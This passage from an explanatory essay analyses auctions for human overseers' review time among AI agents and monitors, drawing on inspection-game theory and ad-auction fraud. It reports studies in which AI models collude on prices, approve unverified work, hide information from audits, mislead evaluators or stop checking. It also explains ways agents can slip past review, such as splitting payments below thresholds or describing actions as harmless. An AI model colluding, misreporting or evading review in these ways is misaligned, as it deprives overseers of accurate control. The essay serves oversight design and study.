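Without planted faults, a fixed reward limits how rare faults can become. With a reward of 50 tokens in the example, checking is no longer worthwhile for monitors once fewer than about 3% of outputs are faulty. Monitors then stop checking, and makers can become careless again. Economists study this as the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that in the game's equilibrium, the rate of violations depends on the inspector's costs and rewards. A harsher penalty for offenders only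 reduces how often inspectors look. This result assumes that both sides calculate perfectly, which real agents may not do.

An experiment in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) suggests that checkers may give up even sooner. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues trained two small language models together, one to write code and the other to submit a test if it suspected a bug. Under one fixed set of rewards, the checker declined to submit a test 99.7% of the time partway through training. The researchers explain that correct answers had become common enough to make checking unrewarding. Yet the coder still gave a wrong answer about 60% of the time at the end of training. This was a single training run, but it shows that the reward may need to be well above the minimum.

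### When monitors share a blind spot

A monitor may also miss the same faults as the agent it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. Applied to faults, it is

missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faults that each one misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose the agent's own checks miss 10% of faults and the monitor misses 5%. If their misses are unrelated, 0.5% of faults get past both. If the agent misses everything that the monitor misses, 5% do. The monitor would then fail to notice half of the faults that the agent left in, despite catching 95% of faults in general.

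Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and also estimated each model's judgement from its internal activity. By one estimate, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, the monitor would then miss 22% of the agent's remaining faults instead of 29%. But in the study's data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by another estimate it rose slightly. A monitor's accuracy may therefore matter more than who made it.

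Models' errors may overlap more as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A second monitor can still find defects that the first misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), when the same model did two reviews, 52% of all the defects found appeared in both, compared with 37–46% when different models did them.

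An auctioneer can detect some of the errors that models share without knowing which claims are true. If two models each accept both "this function rejects expired cards" and "this function accepts expired cards", they share an error. In the written answers that Gorbett and colleagues studied, this check exposed 30–78% of shared errors after a correction for models' tendency to say yes. It can't expose errors that both models make without contradicting themselves. Raising the reward won't help with those errors either, unless it attracts monitors that work differently.

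### Random audits

A random audit needs no bidder. Suppose a maker gains g from a fault that nobody finds, and loses that gain and pays a penalty F if an audit finds it. If the overseer audits a share q of outputs, leaving the fault in brings (1 − q) × g − q × F on average. Audits therefore deter the maker when

q ≥ g ÷ (g + F).

With 5% of outputs audited, the penalty F must be at least 19 times g, the owner's gain from a fault. The penalty can't exceed what the owner has to lose, as *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) points out about deposits. If a fault gains an owner 10 tokens and the owner holds only 50, the overseer would have to audit 17% of outputs.

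This assumes that an audit always finds the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed more defects as on tasks where they missed fewer. Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

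If an audit finds a fault with probability d, q × d replaces q in the condition.

| Chance that an audit finds the fault | Penalty needed if 5% of outputs are audited | Penalty needed if 20% are audited |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19g | 4g |
| 80% | 24g | 5.25g |
| 50% | 39g | 9g |
| 20% | 99g | 24g |

False accusations raise the required penalty further, because they also punish honest makers. If audits find half of the faults but also wrongly fail a fifth of sound outputs, the penalty at a 5% audit rate must be 65g.

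Repeated faults are easier to catch than one-off faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices 80% of the faults in them. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one year and 69% over three. If audits cover 5% of an agent's outputs and catch 80% of the faults in them, a fault that appears in one output has a 4% chance of being caught, while a fault repeated in 50 outputs has an 87% chance of being caught at least once.

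### Why audits must ignore the bids

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar incentive to stay silent. They asked language models how much each part of a question had influenced their answers, then checked some of the claims by changing that part. Every check could lower the model's score through measurement error alone. If the checker concentrates on the parts the model calls important, the model can avoid checks by calling parts unimportant.

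A simulated agent that maximized its score hid 37% of the influential parts. When the checker reserved 10% of its checks for parts chosen regardless of the report, the agent's reporting was about 98% truthful. Five real models also switched between hiding and honesty when they could see the reward for each choice, but they responded much less when they had to work out the incentives themselves. The right share of reviews to reserve will depend on the stakes, but if audits follow the bids, makers can similarly avoid review by bidding low.

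The overseer should announce the audit rate and keep to it, because makers respond to what they believe the rate is. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that deterrence weakens when makers underestimate the rate. The overseer will be tempted to save time by auditing less and raising the penalty. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* identifies the same temptation in its model of inspection.

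Audits can't deter faults that the maker doesn't know about, but they help estimate how many the auction misses. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues propose sending a judge every output that the checker flags, plus a random share of the rest, chosen after the checker has decided what to flag. If the overseer audits 50 of 1,000 unflagged outputs and finds 2 faults, the best estimate is 40 faults among the 1,000, though so small a sample could be far off. The auctioneer can also penalize monitors that checked the faulty outputs and reported nothing.

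### What a penalty means to an AI agent

An owner may care less about losing tokens than about shipping a product on time, so losing permission to run agents without approval may be a stronger penalty than a fine.

A fine affects the agent itself even less. It can influence the agent's next task only if someone trains the model on the result or mentions the fine in its instructions. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues use the word "incentivized" only when training makes a behaviour more likely.

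*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested audits during training. An automatic judge with known weaknesses scored a small model's answers. In a random share of cases, a more reliable score replaced the judge's, and the model was penalized if the judge had overrated its answer by too much. The researchers raised the penalty as they lowered the audit rate, keeping their product constant. A simple theory of deterrence predicts the same result for every such combination.

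| Share of answers audited | Size of fine | Share of comparisons won against the model before this training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Wang, Du and colleagues think rare, large penalties made training erratic because a few penalized answers dominated each update. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently. But a company that trains with penalties probably shouldn't make up for a 2% audit rate by making the penalty enormous.

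Instructions can also affect behavior without a fine. The notice in *Truthgate* mentioned no penalty, so fear of punishment may not explain its effect. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) contrasts deterrence with the theory that people obey rules from an authority they regard as legitimate. The legitimacy theory may describe some models better.

Penalties can also discourage useful work. *LLMs4All* (2025) describes a study in which Choi and Kim used GPT-4 to measure which companies had faced tax audits. Audits reduced tax avoidance, with lasting effects, but also reduced investment. In Agarwal, Lin and colleagues' most successful training run, the coder's wrong answers fell from 62% of tasks to 29%, partly because it declined more tasks.

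### Compulsory review and the time left to sell

Auditing an action afterward may be too late if nobody can undo it. A company can require review of irreversible or high-stakes actions regardless of bids, and auction only the remaining review time. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that stops an agent when it reaches an action on a predefined list. The software should decide whether an action is on the list, because otherwise an agent could avoid review by describing its action as harmless.

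Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the agent actions it examined were irreversible, according to Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*. Suppose each irreversible action takes three minutes to review, agents take 50 actions to produce an output, and the overseer audits 5% of outputs at ten minutes each. The table shows how much of each hour the overseer has left on average.

| Agents' actions per hour | Compulsory review | Random audits | Left to auction |
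|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | 43 minutes (72%) |
| 1,000 | 24 minutes | 10 minutes | 26 minutes (43%) |
| 1,500 | 36 minutes | 15 minutes | 9 minutes (15%) |
| 2,000 | 48 minutes | 20 minutes | None (8 minutes short) |

Compulsory review leaves no time to sell at about 1,760 actions an hour, or roughly ten agents each acting every twenty seconds. The time left depends heavily on the length of the list. If compulsory review covered 1.6% of actions, only two minutes would remain at 1,000 actions an hour. Nearly half of the activity in Anthropic's data was software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to reverse, so a bank or hospital would probably need a longer list. A longer list would also tire the overseer sooner, as in Turan's model.

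Any fixed limit also gives agents a way to avoid review. If the list covers payments above $1,000, an agent can split an $1,800 payment in two. Wang, Du and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a version of their experiment that audited answers when two automatic judges disagreed by more than a set amount. About 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the limit, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, though the difference could be due to chance. The overseer could audit more of the payments just under $1,000, but that would leave less of the hour for other reviews.

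## How could bidders game the auction?

Bidders that want review can also cheat, by making a review look more useful than it was or by paying too little for review slots. Most of these tricks have a counterpart in advertising. The table shows which ones the auction's payments can discourage.

| What a bidder might do | Counterpart in advertising | Can payments deter it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
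| Fake a useful review | Click fraud | No, because the payment follows the faked result | Independent evidence, such as later results |
| Create a fault and report it | Websites that click on the ads they show | Yes, if the fault costs its maker more than the report earns | Checks on who owns which agent |
| Swap a bad record for a new identity | Suspended advertisers that open new accounts | Partly, through an entry fee | Identity checks |
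| Agree to keep prices low | Bidding programs that settle on low bids | Partly, through a reserve price | More bidders |
| Flood the queue | Bad ads submitted in bulk | Yes, through a fee per item | Limits per owner |
| Use up a rival's tokens | Clicking on a rival's ads | Only weakly | Audits of losing items |

### Faking a useful review

In advertising, the usual sign that an ad is useful is a click, which is easy to fake. *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2012) explains who gains from false clicks. Websites that show ads typically keep about 70% of what advertisers pay for the clicks. An advertiser can fake clicks on a rival's ads to make the rival pay for them. The ad network also earns more if it lets false clicks through, though it risks its reputation.

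Estimates of click fraud depend on which clicks people count. According to Search Engine Land's *Google: Click Fraud Is 0.02% Of Clicks*, Google said in 2007 that fewer than 10% of clicks were invalid, a figure that included harmless double clicks, and that it refunded fewer than 0.02% after advertisers complained. A monitoring firm put the industry's fraud rate at 14.2%. Such firms often counted clicks that Google had never charged for, and Google (2006) found that their reports included clicks it had never recorded. But Google's figures leave out fraud that neither Google nor advertisers noticed.

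Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026) describes a more recent study by the analyst Mike Ryan of over 550 million clicks on online shopping ads from late 2025. According to Briefly's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks*, nearly one in five clicks on Google's display network was invalid, and most of those clicks were accidental. On partner sites that show Google's search ads, over 10% of clicks were invalid, and most of those looked deliberate. Google classified the clicks itself, so these figures too cover only the invalid clicks it detected.

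Dave and colleagues found a way for advertisers to estimate fraud themselves. The advertiser takes some users to its site as soon as they click the ad and makes others wait on an extra page, which people with no interest in the ad are more likely to leave. It also runs a control ad made of nonsense words, assuming that almost nobody clicks it out of real interest.

Suppose 1,000 visitors go straight to the site and 50 of them buy something. Another 500 get through the extra page, and 40 of them buy. The control ad, shown equally often, brings 100 visitors through that page, so about 400 of the 500 were genuine. That means one in ten genuine visitors buys. Only one in twenty direct visitors bought, which suggests that half of them were genuine. A reliable estimate takes about 25 buyers, which a small advertiser may wait a long time to get. While testing the method on ten large networks, Dave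 and colleagues found seven attacks that major networks weren't blocking.

An auctioneer could use the equivalent of a control ad by sending overseers a few warnings with no real content. Suppose overseers mark 10% of these as useful, and 30% of the warnings a monitor sends. If they mark every sound warning as useful, and unsound ones at the same 10% rate as the control warnings, then about 22% of the monitor's warnings are sound. The control warnings would take up some of the overseers' time.

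In a report on Google quoted by Search Engine Watch, Tuzhilin argues that pay-per-click advertising has no built-in protection against fraud. Results such as whether a fix stopped the failures are harder to fake than an overseer's first impression, but they take longer to arrive.

### Persuading the overseer

A bidder can also earn a good verdict by being convincing. In 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that training on human approval taught a model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. Training that rewarded only correct answers increased correctness, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell.

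AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters in four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

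The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it supplies. After coaching, experts tied with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which how much factual information a model's replies contained mattered more than the model's size or how well it tailored them to the listener.

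These experiments tested conversation, whereas an overseer can check a warning against the code it describes. But an overseer with five minutes won't check 30 facts. The auctioneer could cap the length of each bidder's case, though this would somewhat disadvantage honest monitors whose warnings need a long explanation. A second reviewer who rereads a few random items would be harder to sway if they saw only the evidence and the outcome.

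### Creating faults in order to report them

If monitors earn rewards for finding faults, two owners could collude. One owner's agent leaves a fault in its work, the other owner's monitor reports it, and the owners split the reward. In the earlier example, monitors needed a reward of 167 tokens to keep checking when 1% of outputs were faulty. If the penalty for producing a fault were 50 tokens, the pair would gain 117 tokens each time.

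A penalty above 167 tokens would make this unprofitable, and nobody would have to prove that the owners were working together. But an owner whose agent made an honest mistake would pay the same penalty. The auctioneer can reduce this problem by planting faults in another 5% of outputs. Monitors then find faults more often, so a reward of about 28 tokens covers their checks, and the penalty needs to be only slightly higher than the reward.

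The penalty doesn't help if a monitor can put a fault in another team's work, because the wrong team is then penalized. Monitors should therefore be able to read other teams' work but not change it.

### Spending a good record and escaping a bad one

The scoring method described earlier starts every bidder with ten imaginary reviews, one of them useful. A bidder that then asks 30 easy questions, all worth answering, raises its score from 0.1 to 31/40, or 0.78. One worthless item lowers it only to 31/41, or 0.76. The score falls to 0.5 only after 22 worthless items in a row.

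The auctioneer could instead weight each review by how long it took. If the easy questions and the imaginary reviews took two minutes each, a single worthless item that took 45 minutes would cut the score from 0.78 to 0.50. But an honest monitor's score would fall by the same amount after one long false alarm.

A bidder with a bad record may register again to reset its score. After 30 useless reviews its score is 1/40, or 0.025, but if registering again is free, the score returns to 0.1. Nobody will then keep a score below 0.1, so only good records carry any information. The auctioneer could start newcomers at 0.025 too, but an honest newcomer would then have to state a value four times as high to win the same slot.

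Charging an entry fee for each new identity gives bidders a reason to keep their old one. Suppose a dishonest bidder can gain 60 tokens from each new identity before its score collapses. A fee of 60 tokens removes the profit, but an honest monitor that gains 4 tokens per review needs 15 reviews to recover the fee. A monitor that will run for only one afternoon probably won't join. The auctioneer could refund the fee after 15 useful reviews, but a dishonest bidder could earn the refund by submitting easy questions.

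Ad platforms face this problem on a huge scale. PPC News Feed (2026) reports that in 2025 Google blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads and suspended 24.9 million accounts. Google's models also use the age of an advertiser's account and its behavior, according to Sharma's *Google Ads Safety Report 2025 年版のハイライト*. Google says it stopped over 99% of the ads that broke its rules before anyone saw them, though it can count only the violations it eventually found. It also says it cut wrongful suspensions by 80%, so it had been suspending honest advertisers too.

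A company can avoid much of this by attaching the record to the owner, who can't easily change identity. But a new and better monitor would then inherit its predecessor's bad score.

### Taking turns to keep prices low

Two owners who compete for the same slot every day could save tokens by taking turns bidding. The main harm is that the slot may go to the less valuable item. Suppose each owner's item is equally likely to be worth 20 or 100 on any day. Giving the slot to the better item produces 80 on average, while taking turns produces 60. The owners can also use the tokens they save to outbid everyone else.

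This arrangement can hold without any communication, as Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, explain. Suppose winners pay their own bids, a slot is worth 1 to each bidder, and the price is close to zero. A bidder that takes the slot out of turn gains 1 today. The other then bids its full value from that point on, so neither gains anything again. A bidder that waits gains 1 tomorrow and 1 every second day after that. If it values a gain tomorrow at γ times the same gain today, waiting is at least as good when

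γ ÷ (1 − γ²) ≥ 1, which means γ ≥ 0.62.

Bidders can sustain turn-taking more easily in a second-price auction. The bidder whose turn it is can bid high without paying more, and a rival would have to pay that high bid to take the slot.

Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulated bidders couldn't take turns, because they didn't remember past auctions. They used Q-learning, a method of finding the most profitable action by trial and error. Two of these programs bid repeatedly for something worth 1 to each, in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, the seller's average revenue settled at 0.95 per auction under the second-price rule but only 0.24 when winners paid their own bids. Under that rule, a winner learns to bid just one step above its rival, so bids tend to drift back down after each round of experimenting. When the programs also learned the lowest bid that would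 have won, and used it to re-evaluate every possible bid, they competed almost perfectly.

The advantage of the second-price rule may not carry over to other bidders. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) simulated a wider range of programs and found that the number of bidders usually affected revenue far more than the payment rule did. When programs spread a fixed budget over many auctions, as owners with tokens would, revenue was higher if winners paid their own bids. Budgets also lowered bids in a way that resembled collusion, so an auctioneer who sees low bids can't assume that the bidders are colluding.

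Under VCG, a bidder acting alone does best by bidding honestly, but bidders can still gain by lying together. In the sixty-minute example, A and D each owed 16 tokens on average for keeping B out. If both overstate their values so that each one's weighted bid rises from 20 to 36, both payments fall to zero, because C with either one of them now looks as valuable as C with B.

The overseer reads the same items as before, so only the payments change. But the same false bids would win even if A and D were worth only 5 each after weighting. The hour would then produce 100 instead of the 126 available from B and C. A reserve price of 1 token per minute would make this unprofitable, because A and D would owe a total of 15 tokens for reviews worth 10. It would also exclude honestly bid items worth less than the reserve.

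### Language models that collude

Language models can keep prices high without being told to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and couldn't communicate, but their prices still ended up above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 did the same in February 2026, with an average price of 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

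Fish and colleagues also had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid in repeated auctions where winners paid their own bids. They told some pairs that lower winning bids bring higher profits, and others that higher bids win more often. Over 12 runs with each wording, each pair kept on average about 23% of the item's value with the first and about 1% with the second. An owner could therefore cause collusion with a sentence that looks like ordinary advice.

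In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Oversight could reduce the collusion, but urgency could keep prices high even when a regulator was watching. An auctioneer could stop bidding agents from messaging each other, though agents that share work may need to. Reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough to catch collusion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a study in which the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful to its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

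Collusion may also continue after its cause is gone. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. A rule required them to see a complete log before approving it, but the log was always too long for the messages they could send. Many pairs began approving work without the complete log, because the work was usually sound and they earned rewards for correct verdicts. Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models, then continued each pair under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents still approved.

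| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| A notice that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| An unexplained penalty for each unverified approval | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped and both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fines alone had no significant effect. An auctioneer could regularly erase bidding agents' memories, but the agents would also forget what the overseer finds useful. When Cahyono instead let the agents send complete logs, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. These agents had colluded under a rule that made approval impossible, so their behavior may be a poor guide to how agents would act if they could obey the rule but profit from breaking it.

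### Do copies of one model collude more easily?

Copies of a model might predict each other more easily, and some evidence suggests that they cooperate more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models and found that most cooperated at least as much with copies of themselves as with others. But in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), telling models that they were playing against themselves sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their contributions to a shared pot, by at most 4 points.

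*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports the most direct test. Four sellers, each run by a cheap model from one of four companies, set prices for 200 periods without communicating. Lee ran each mix of models 20 times and measured what share of the extra profit from perfect collusion the sellers captured.

| Sellers | Share of the extra profit captured |
|---|---|
| Four copies of Claude | 79% |
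| Four copies of Gemini | 72% |
| Four copies of DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four copies of GPT | None |
| Two of Claude and two of Gemini | 92% |
| One of each model | 2% |

The copies of GPT weren't competing, and their prices mostly drifted so high that they lost customers. The average was 31% across all mixed markets and 40% across markets of copies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) also found that pairing models from different companies did not reliably disrupt collusion. In that study, an outside enforcement system reduced collusion, but telling the models not to collude did not.

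Differences in agents' goals and information seem to weaken collusion more than differences in their models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient agents running the same model raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 21% when a larger model was paired with a smaller one. It fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. With three patient agents the increase rose to 36%, but with five it was 3%.

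An auctioneer who wants competition should try to attract more independent owners before considering which models they use. Adding owners may help less if many of them use the same bidding program with the same instructions.

### Flooding the queue and draining rivals

An owner who floods the auction with items can do harm even if none wins a slot, because the auctioneer has to score every one. A fee of 0.1 tokens per item would cost an owner 3 tokens for 30 items and 1,000 tokens for 10,000. Flooding can also reduce the share of outputs that random audits cover. Fifty audits a day cover 5% of 1,000 outputs but 0.5% of 10,000, so the overseer should audit potentially harmful outputs at a higher rate.

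Draining a rival's budget is harder to prevent. Suppose a monitor values a slot at 100 tokens in a second-price auction, and the next serious bidder offers 20. If another bidder with nothing worth reviewing bids 95, the monitor still wins but pays 95 instead of 20, so a budget of 400 buys 4 reviews instead of 20.

The rival risks winning a slot it doesn't want. If the monitor stays out of one auction in five, the rival wins that one and pays 20 tokens. On average, it spends 4 tokens per auction to cost the monitor 60. If the auctioneer charged only for useful reviews, the rival would pay nothing.

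Returning spent tokens to the owners can even make this profitable. If ten owners share the returned tokens equally, the rival receives 6 of the monitor's extra 60 tokens, more than the 4 it spends. Giving each owner a fixed allowance would remove this gain, but the auctioneer would then have to adjust the allowances to keep prices steady.

Some advertisers likewise click on competitors' ads to waste their budgets, according to Google's *We protect you from invalid activity and advertising fraud*. Google filters out such clicks before billing or credits the advertiser later, as Google's *About the Invalid Activity Credit Report* explains. An auctioneer could audit a few losing items, penalise owners who repeatedly bid on nothing, and refund the monitor. But the refund may come too late if the monitor has already been unable to afford to submit an urgent warning.

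Hiding past prices would make it harder for a rival to bid just below the monitor. But Banchio and Skrzypacz's results suggest that when winners pay their own bids, bidding programs compete better if they learn the lowest bid that would have won.

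## What did ad auctions do to their audience and to the firms that ran them?

Bidders adapt to an auction, and so do the people who see what it selects and the company that runs it. People who keep seeing poor ads stop looking at ads, and a company that controls the rules can raise prices without telling anyone. The advertising industry has dealt with both problems for more than two decades.

### How people learn to ignore ads

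Google's researchers call a lasting fall in how readily people click ads "blindness" and a lasting rise "sightedness". Both are hard to measure because they are small and slow. If Google showed more ads for three months, the number of clicks would change immediately, before users had learned to click more or less readily. The season or an unrelated change to the page could then affect clicks more than this learning did.

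Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how the company isolated the learning. In the simpler design, one group sees a changed page for about three months while another sees the usual page. Both groups then see the same page, so any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw before. But this design gives no results until the three months are over.

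To track the change in people's behavior as it happens, Google also picks a new random set of people (strictly, browser cookies) each day from those who usually see the unchanged page, and shows them the changed one. It then compares them with people who have seen the changed page for months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the one-day group clicks 5.0% of the ads and the long-term group clicks 4.5%. Both groups see the same page, so months of experience must have reduced clicking by a tenth.

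The researchers followed ten changes to the number of ads or the way Google ranked them. Each time, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly along the curve

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt)),

with the same learning rate k for all ten. If half of the change took one month, a three-month study would capture seven eighths of it. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that blindness and sightedness depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the pages those ads led to. The researchers had few studies to learn from, because each took months, and they found changes to the page's design much harder to predict.

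Google acted on these results. In 2011 it changed its ranking formula to count the long-term effect of showing an ad, and it later cut the number of search ads on phones by about 50% over two years. It estimated that revenue would rise in the long run because people would click more of the ads that remained.

Slides by Google (2023), later an exhibit in the US antitrust case over its search business, describe a project called Melting Pot, in which the company raised its reserve prices and showed far fewer ads. Revenue per search fell sharply and took several weeks to recover, while total revenue took several months to recover. The number of searches also seems to have risen by about 0.4% as people learned that the page had improved. The slides are Google's account of its own business, but they were confidential, so Google did not write them to impress the public.

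A higher reserve price for an overseer's time might also look like a mistake at first. Suppose a low reserve lets through 30 items a day, 6 of them faulty, and the overseer catches half of the faults, or 3. A higher reserve lets through 20 items, 5 of them faulty, so an overseer who still catches half will average only 2.5 a day. The higher reserve leads to more caught faults only once the overseer catches over 60% of them, and a manager who judged the change after a week might cancel it before then.

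### Losing attention without losing the audience

Other platforms have found smaller learning effects. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, varied the minimum gap between ads from 3 to 9 (the usual gap was 6). About a million members had each gap for three months. Much as Google had done, the researchers compared them with members who got the same gap only 0.42% of the time. Members who saw more ads gradually became less likely to click each one, but this learning effect was much smaller than the immediate effect. Daily users adapted quickly, while occasional users were still adapting when the three months ended.

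A full-time reviewer may likewise adapt to a poor queue within days, while a lawyer who reviews agents' work once a month may take most of a year. A trial that suits the full-time reviewer would be too short for the lawyer.

People also rarely leave because of ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension and found that hiding 82% of ads increased their time on the platform by only 6%. Visitors to a personal website were more sensitive to ads. Gwern (2017), in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, randomly switched banner ads on and off in two-day blocks for over nine months and estimated that showing them to every reader would cut traffic by 14%.

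An overseer can't leave, so their review hours or the number of items they clear would not show whether they had stopped paying attention. The number of faults they catch is a better measure.

### Measuring learned attention in reviewers

A company could copy Google's simpler design, using the planted faults described earlier. For three months, one group of overseers would get a queue with a low reserve price and many useless items, and another would get a queue with a high reserve price. Both groups would then get the same queue, including the planted faults. If the first group caught fewer faults, seeing so many useless items probably made them read less carefully.

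The difficulty is the number of overseers. By a standard calculation, detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 planted faults per group. With 20 overseers per group, each given five planted faults a day, the test would take 11 working days. If half of a learned change fades in a month, nearly 30% of it would be gone by then.

Google's daily design avoids this because the long-term group never goes back to the usual queue. Each day, the company would give the low-reserve queue to one or two randomly chosen overseers who normally have the better queue, and compare their catch rate with that of colleagues who have had the low-reserve queue for months. But with so few people switched each day, the comparison could take most of a year.

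Gwern's approach of turning ads on and off for whole periods would work even with a single overseer, but each period would have to last months. Someone who has learned over several weeks to skim warnings will probably skim them on good days too, so two-day blocks would hide the effect.

A company could also estimate learning from an ordinary experiment. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a method that Microsoft has used in many of its experiments, which compares how the groups change over time. Suppose the catch rate falls from 80% to 70% for overseers with the poor queue, and from 80% to 77% for the others. The poor queue then accounts for 7 of the 10 points of decline. This method needs no extra groups, but its estimate will be wrong if something else affects the two queues differently, such as a new model that makes faults harder to spot in only one of them. Hohnhold and colleagues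 found it basically impossible to adjust for such changes in their own data, so they designed special experiments.

### What a reserve price is for

Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, tested reserve prices in a large field experiment on Yahoo's search ads. Yahoo used the theory of revenue-maximizing auctions to guide new reserves in a randomly selected group of auctions. It kept the old reserve of 10 cents in the control group, according to *Reserve prices in ad auctions* (2010). The new reserves raised revenue substantially, as the theory had predicted.

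In the basic theory, the seller has no other use for the slot and bidders' values come independently from the same range. The reserve r that brings in the most revenue then satisfies

r = (1 − F(r)) ÷ f(r),

where F(r) is the chance that a bidder's value is below r, and f(r) is how densely values cluster around r. If every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the best reserve is 50, however many bidders there are. The seller sometimes fails to sell, but earns more when only one bidder is above 50.

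An overseer's company has a different aim. Suppose it auctions single review slots to two such bidders, and each review uses energy and time worth 20 to the company. The table shows average results per slot when both bid honestly.

| Reserve | Share of slots sold | Tokens collected | Value of reviews to the bidders | Value after the cost of the overseer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33.3 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
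| 20 | 96% | 36.3 | 66.1 | 46.9 |
| 50 | 75% | 41.7 | 58.3 | 43.3 |

The reserve that maximizes token revenue does worst for the company because it leaves a quarter of the slots empty, including many worth selling. The best reserve is 20, the cost of the overseer's time. In this example it barely improves on having no reserve, so the stronger reason to set one is its effect on what the overseer learns to expect from the queue, which the calculation doesn't include.

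A reserve price is also a poor filter when bidders must win a certain number of slots. In a field experiment at a large publisher, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* found that reserve prices raised revenue by 35% compared with a reserve of zero. It also found evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of showings to reach enough people. An owner who must prove that a person reviewed 20 of its outputs a month would similarly pay the reserve for outputs that hardly need review.

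### Price increases that advertisers couldn't see

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in United States v. Google that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. He found that Google had raised the price of those ads by adjusting the auction, in steps small enough for advertisers to mistake them for ordinary fluctuations.

One adjustment, called squashing, narrowed the gap between ads' predicted clickthrough rates. This makes a winner with a high score pay more, because it raises the runner-up's weighted bid. In the earlier example with three ads, ad A cost its advertiser 12 ÷ 5 = $2.40 a click. If the search engine had raised ad B's score from 2 to 3, ad A would have stayed in first place but cost 18 ÷ 5 = $3.60 a click with the same bids. Google also raised prices by charging more for additions to ads. It sometimes swapped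 ads with similar ranks too, which raised prices by giving advertisers a reason to bid higher.

An auctioneer of review time could do the same. In the sixty-minute example, the overseer read A, C and D, and B lost with a quality score of 0.9. If the auctioneer quietly raised B's score to 0.98, B would still lose, but A's price on success would rise from 80 tokens to 96, C's from 120 to about 131, and D's from 20 to 24, and none of the three could tell why.

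Even an auctioneer's own staff may struggle to separate good reasons for a change from bad ones. Google said in its slides that its reserves both set prices and protect users from poor ads. It mostly used them for protection, but this also changed prices.

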